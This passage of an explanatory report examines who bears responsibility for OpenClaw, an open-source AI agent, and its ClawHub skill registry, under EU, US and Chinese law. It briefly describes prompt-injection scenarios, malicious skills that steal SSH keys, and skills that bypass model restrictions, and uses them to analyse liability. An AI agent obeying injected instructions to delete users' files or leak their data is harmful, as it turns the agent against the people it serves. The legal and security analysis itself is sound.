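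A single accountable party is harder to replace. According to Lin, organisations mainly want a stronger common standard for security, safety and governance before they adopt such agents. A company can appoint someone to configure OpenClaw, approve skills and answer for the result, but in a family all of this generally falls to the person who set up the assistant, who often doesn't realise it.

### Volunteers, OpenAI and forks

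The maintainers would need people to carry out any further duties. By mid-February, OpenClaw had 3,400 open pull requests. In spring, OpenClaw reported that most maintainers had day jobs and that two people handled releases, which Steinberger had previously handled alone. In one month, its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of these, or around two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. A more accurate scanner would give reviewers more time for skills like the fake TradingView assistants.

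Contributors can also waste the maintainers' time or mislead them. GitHub describes people who copied others' pull requests to build a record of accepted work, because the maintainers had used that record as a sign of trustworthiness. The maintainers now ask for evidence such as screenshots and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with an AI agent. They also use AI to review code. This is probably unavoidable with around 500 merged changes a day, but it leaves people less time to understand each change.

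It would be unreasonable to hold unpaid volunteers to the standards of a large company, but this excuse has weakened over the year. The foundation now pays ten people, Tencent and Red Hat pay maintainers of their own, and OpenAI supplies computing power and security tools. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers must sort through more reports in the same limited time, and says that security engineers check the company's findings first. With this support, it would be reasonable to expect the foundation to pay for safer defaults and a few human reviewers, even if it can't afford to inspect every skill.

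OpenAI's help also makes the project dependent on the company. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he wrote that it had strongly committed to letting him spend time on OpenClaw. He still makes the main decisions, so a change in OpenAI's priorities could affect the project even though the foundation is formally independent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has misused this position, and the 24 flaws found in the audit it supported are some evidence that it has not.

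The usual safeguard in open source is the *fork*, a copy of the code that others can develop separately. If the foundation made choices that users hated, anyone could continue from the last version they liked. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks on GitHub by 26 August, but people often make a fork just to propose a change, so this figure is a poor measure of how many serious alternatives exist. A real successor would need its own maintainers to handle a similarly large number of reports and changes. It would also need a registry, since copying OpenClaw's code doesn't provide ClawHub's reviewers or its publishers' accounts.

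Forks can divide responsibility further. Steinberger told GitHub that companies often maintain a fork without contributing anything back. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, each of those companies has to copy the fix into its own version, and its customers may not know that the product contains OpenClaw's code. Microsoft sets a better example by contributing improvements to OpenClaw while building products on it. Its customers also have a company to call when something goes wrong, unlike people who install OpenClaw themselves.

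## What the law requires of each party

In the European Union, a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw will soon be legally responsible for OpenClaw's flaws as well as its own. The foundation that gives the code away has much lighter duties, and a hobbyist who publishes a free skill has almost none. The United States leaves more to contracts and lawsuits, while Chinese authorities have mainly restricted what state employees may install. No court has yet applied the main European rules to an assistant like OpenClaw, because the rules are so new.

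### When free software counts as commercial

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. It applies to free software only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". This most obviously means charging for the software, but supply can also be commercial if the supplier uses the software to make money from other services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility.

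A free download can therefore be commercial. RADAAR's plugin on ClawHub forwards every call to the company's server. If the company charges for that service, the plugin probably counts as commercial.

A project doesn't become commercial by publishing regular releases, by receiving money or code from companies, or by being developed by a non-profit that spends everything it earns, after costs, on non-profit aims. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), under the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 a project can also take donations that exceed its costs without becoming commercial, unless the donations are in effect a price for access. The guidance isn't legally binding.

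OpenClaw passes these tests fairly easily. It is free, a non-profit maintains it, and its usage statistics are optional.

### Whether the foundation is a steward

The act has a separate category, the *open-source software steward*, for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable.

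The OpenClaw Foundation appears to qualify. Its stated purpose is to "steward" the project, and it pays engineers to work on the code. The software also counts as intended for commercial use if companies that build it into paid products regularly contribute code or money, as Microsoft does with code. However, no authority or court has confirmed the foundation's status.

Only a legal person can be a steward, so Steinberger, as an individual, could not have been one when the first malicious skills appeared in January. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, but this shouldn't exclude the foundation from being a steward. Although the Commission's guidance holds whoever controls development and releases responsible for free software, the definition of a steward depends on support rather than control. If the foundation charged for OpenClaw Enterprise, it would be the manufacturer of that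 version and the steward of the free one.

A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and sharing of information about them. It must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the market and report certain problems. But the European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines, so an authority has little financial leverage over an American non-profit that ignores it.

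### Reporting now, secure products from 2027

Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, written after the Commission finalised its guidance, gives the same dates. Manufacturers report through a shared platform to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

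| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround exists | One month after the fuller notification |

The start date for stewards is less certain. The early date covers Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers, while the article that extends parts of it to stewards is among the rules that apply from 2027. But the act's preamble gives September 2026 as the start date for reporting duties in general, so a cautious foundation would already be reporting.

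What OpenClaw has to report depends on the act's definition of a vulnerability, not on OpenClaw's own policy. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that steals people's mail might fit, though no authority has decided this. The duty to report severe incidents is narrower for stewards, since it covers only incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. A break-in to the system that builds OpenClaw's releases would qualify. A malicious skill on ClawHub probably wouldn't, because ClawHub is for distributing skills, not developing OpenClaw.

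From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company selling an assistant that runs strangers' skills with the sandbox off might struggle to defend that default. The company must also check the free components it uses, tell their maintainers about any flaw it finds and, where appropriate, share its fix. These duties could help address Steinberger's complaint about companies that maintain forks and contribute nothing back.

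Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make someone a distributor under the act. ClawHub's main duties therefore come from other laws.

### Who pays for damage in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Member states must write these rules into national law. The rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the official journal in May 2026, changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

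The directive now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or someone else's. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so OpenClaw's free version should be exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free part. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service or use the directive to recover the damages from the foundation.

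An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability, though a victim's own fault can. A court might consider it careless to paste an unknown command into a terminal, but it might also take into account that the assistant told the user to do it.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property or data used for work. The owner of a wedding video may have a claim if a commercial assistant deletes the only copy. If the assistant emails a bank statement to a thief, the directive probably doesn't apply because the data still exists, although data protection law might. Nobody has yet tested whether stolen cryptocurrency counts as damaged property.

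It is unclear whether a skill counts as a product. According to a recital reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, "information" is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the contents of files such as e-books or to mere source code. A SKILL.md file without scripts resembles a written manual, but an agent can act on it directly, as a computer does with a program. No court has ruled on whether such a file should be treated like a manual or a program, and the answer matters mainly for skills that companies supply commercially.

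Model providers are closer to the ordinary case because a model offered as an online service is software, but a victim would have to show that the model was defective. It is unclear how much resistance to prompt injection people are entitled to expect when every provider acknowledges that some attacks succeed.

### ClawHub as a host

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, protects a host from liability for illegal material that users upload, as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once the host knows, it has to act quickly or lose this protection. It has no general duty to monitor uploads, and it doesn't lose the protection by voluntarily looking for illegal material. Scanning skills therefore doesn't by itself end ClawHub's protection, but a scan that correctly identifies malware may give ClawHub knowledge that requires it to act.

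Hosts must also let anyone report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove it. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub accepts reports about skills from signed-in users, which may be too restrictive to meet the first requirement. Larger platforms also need a formal complaints system, but small enterprises are exempt from this requirement. The foundation, which had ten named staff at its launch, may qualify for the exemption.

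The act may not cover a free registry run by a non-profit, because it applies to services normally provided for payment. But the Commission has applied it to Wikipedia, so ClawHub can't assume it is exempt.

The protection covers what users upload, but a "Pass" is ClawHub's own statement. Someone who relied on one and lost money might have a claim under national law, though no court has decided such a case. The Product Liability Directive probably adds little. The European Parliament summarises it as making platforms liable for defective products sold on them, but this applies only if consumers can buy from traders there and would reasonably think the platform itself was the supplier. Most hobbyists giving away skills aren't traders. Even when both conditions are met, the platform can avoid liability by promptly identifying a responsible company in the EU.

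### Authors of malicious skills

An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise breaking into computers, damaging data, or distributing programs designed mainly for these purposes. The offences require intent, so they would cover the `day-planner` author, who hid a line that steals SSH keys in a calendar script, but not an author who makes a careless mistake. The user's decision to install the skill is no defence if the author lied about what it did.

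A skill made only of English text is a little harder to prosecute as a tool, because the directive refers to a "computer programme". But if an agent follows the text and copies someone's keys, prosecutors can charge the author with the break-in itself. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is broader on this point, because one of its offences covers sending a "program, information, code, or command" that intentionally causes damage.

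`money-radar`, which steered users towards the publisher's referral links, fits computer-crime law less well. Laws on fraud or hidden advertising seem more applicable. In practice, the bigger obstacle is finding the authors, since investigators know most of them only by their account names.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts generally enforce disclaimers such as the "as is" clause in OpenClaw's licence, though a disclaimer may not protect someone who acted fraudulently or with extreme carelessness. A disclaimer also doesn't bind people who never accepted the licence. If an assistant cancels a stranger's gym booking, as happened in Australia in August, the stranger could sue OpenClaw for negligence. The assistant's user would be the more obvious person to sue, because the user gave it the task.

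To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which makes stolen money difficult to recover. A 1997 federal law generally protects unpaid volunteers of non-profits from liability for ordinary negligence. It might cover OpenClaw's volunteer maintainers, but not someone who publishes a skill independently.

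People suing over a defective product don't have to prove carelessness, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let defective-product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts.

ClawHub has strong protection under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. The law doesn't cover the service's own statements or promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), an appeals court rejected a negligence claim over fake profiles that Yahoo had hosted but allowed a claim over its alleged promise to remove them. A user harmed by a skill marked "Pass" could try a similar argument, but no court appears to have considered one about a skill registry.

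### Restrictions in China

*China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (Bloomberg Law, 11 March 2026) reported that Chinese agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's version of the same Bloomberg report, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), adds that some notices banned it outright, including on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required approval first. One person said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. The report relies on unnamed people, and two government bodies didn't immediately answer questions about it.

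These restrictions applied to workplaces and were not a national ban. At the same time, Tencent and other companies were releasing their own versions, and local authorities in Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

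In June, China's computer emergency centre warned that people who use skills to bypass a model's restrictions or mine cryptocurrency could lose their accounts and face legal consequences, according to *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026). Unlike most of the rules above, this puts the user at legal risk as well as the skill's author. The centre advised people to get skills only from official channels and to give them as little access as possible. Limiting access is the more useful advice, since the ClawHavoc skills came from OpenClaw's own registry.

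### A volunteer's careless skill

Suppose a developer publishes `photo-shrink` for free, and an oddly named photo can make its script run an attacker's command. Someone emails a user such a photo, and the command deletes the user's pictures.

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Product Liability Directive covers the volunteer, because the skill is free and makes no money. The victim could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, in Europe or the United States, but would have to prove that the volunteer should have noticed the flaw. The volunteer may also have too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. ClawHub is unlikely to be liable for a flaw it didn't know about. The attacker has committed a crime but may be impossible to find.

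If the author used the skill to promote a paid photo service, the skill might count as commercial, and the victim could then try to claim under the directive without proving carelessness.

### A paid hosted assistant

Suppose a company runs OpenClaw on its own servers and charges customers €15 a month. A hostile email gets one customer's assistant to delete years of family photos.

The Cyber Resilience Act may not apply, because under the Commission's guidance, software that customers only access remotely is generally a service and not a product. If the company also supplies a phone app that can't work without its servers, the act would cover both. The Product Liability Directive includes software supplied as a service, so the customer could claim compensation if the company launched the assistant on or after 9 December 2026. An assistant launched earlier would generally fall under the 1985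 directive, which didn't mention software.

The customer would have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company would probably reply that no assistant can resist every prompt injection. The customer could answer that a backup, or a rule against deleting files without permission, would have prevented the loss. If the evidence is too technical for the customer to prove the defect, the court can presume the defect once the customer shows that it is likely. No court has yet heard this argument about an agent.

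In the United States, the outcome would depend much more on the company's terms of service, which might limit damages to a few months' fees.

### An employee's own installation

Suppose an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop without asking, adds `day-planner`, and loses the key to a server that holds customers' records.

The employer bears most of the consequences. Under EU data protection law, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and it may owe customers compensation. It can't use the Product Liability Directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim.

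The employee may face discipline or dismissal, but several European countries limit how much employers can recover from workers for ordinary mistakes. In the United States, breaking a company's software policy is unlikely to be a computer crime on its own. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who misuses access they already have doesn't break the main federal hacking law. At a Chinese state bank, the same installation might violate an explicit ban.

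An employer is in a weaker position if it never told staff what was allowed. *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), a note from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, recommended in February that organisations adopt strong policies, controls and oversight for these tools. A written ban makes the employee's breach easier to prove, but it won't stop the theft. Preventing staff from installing the program, or giving them an isolated version, would also protect the customers.
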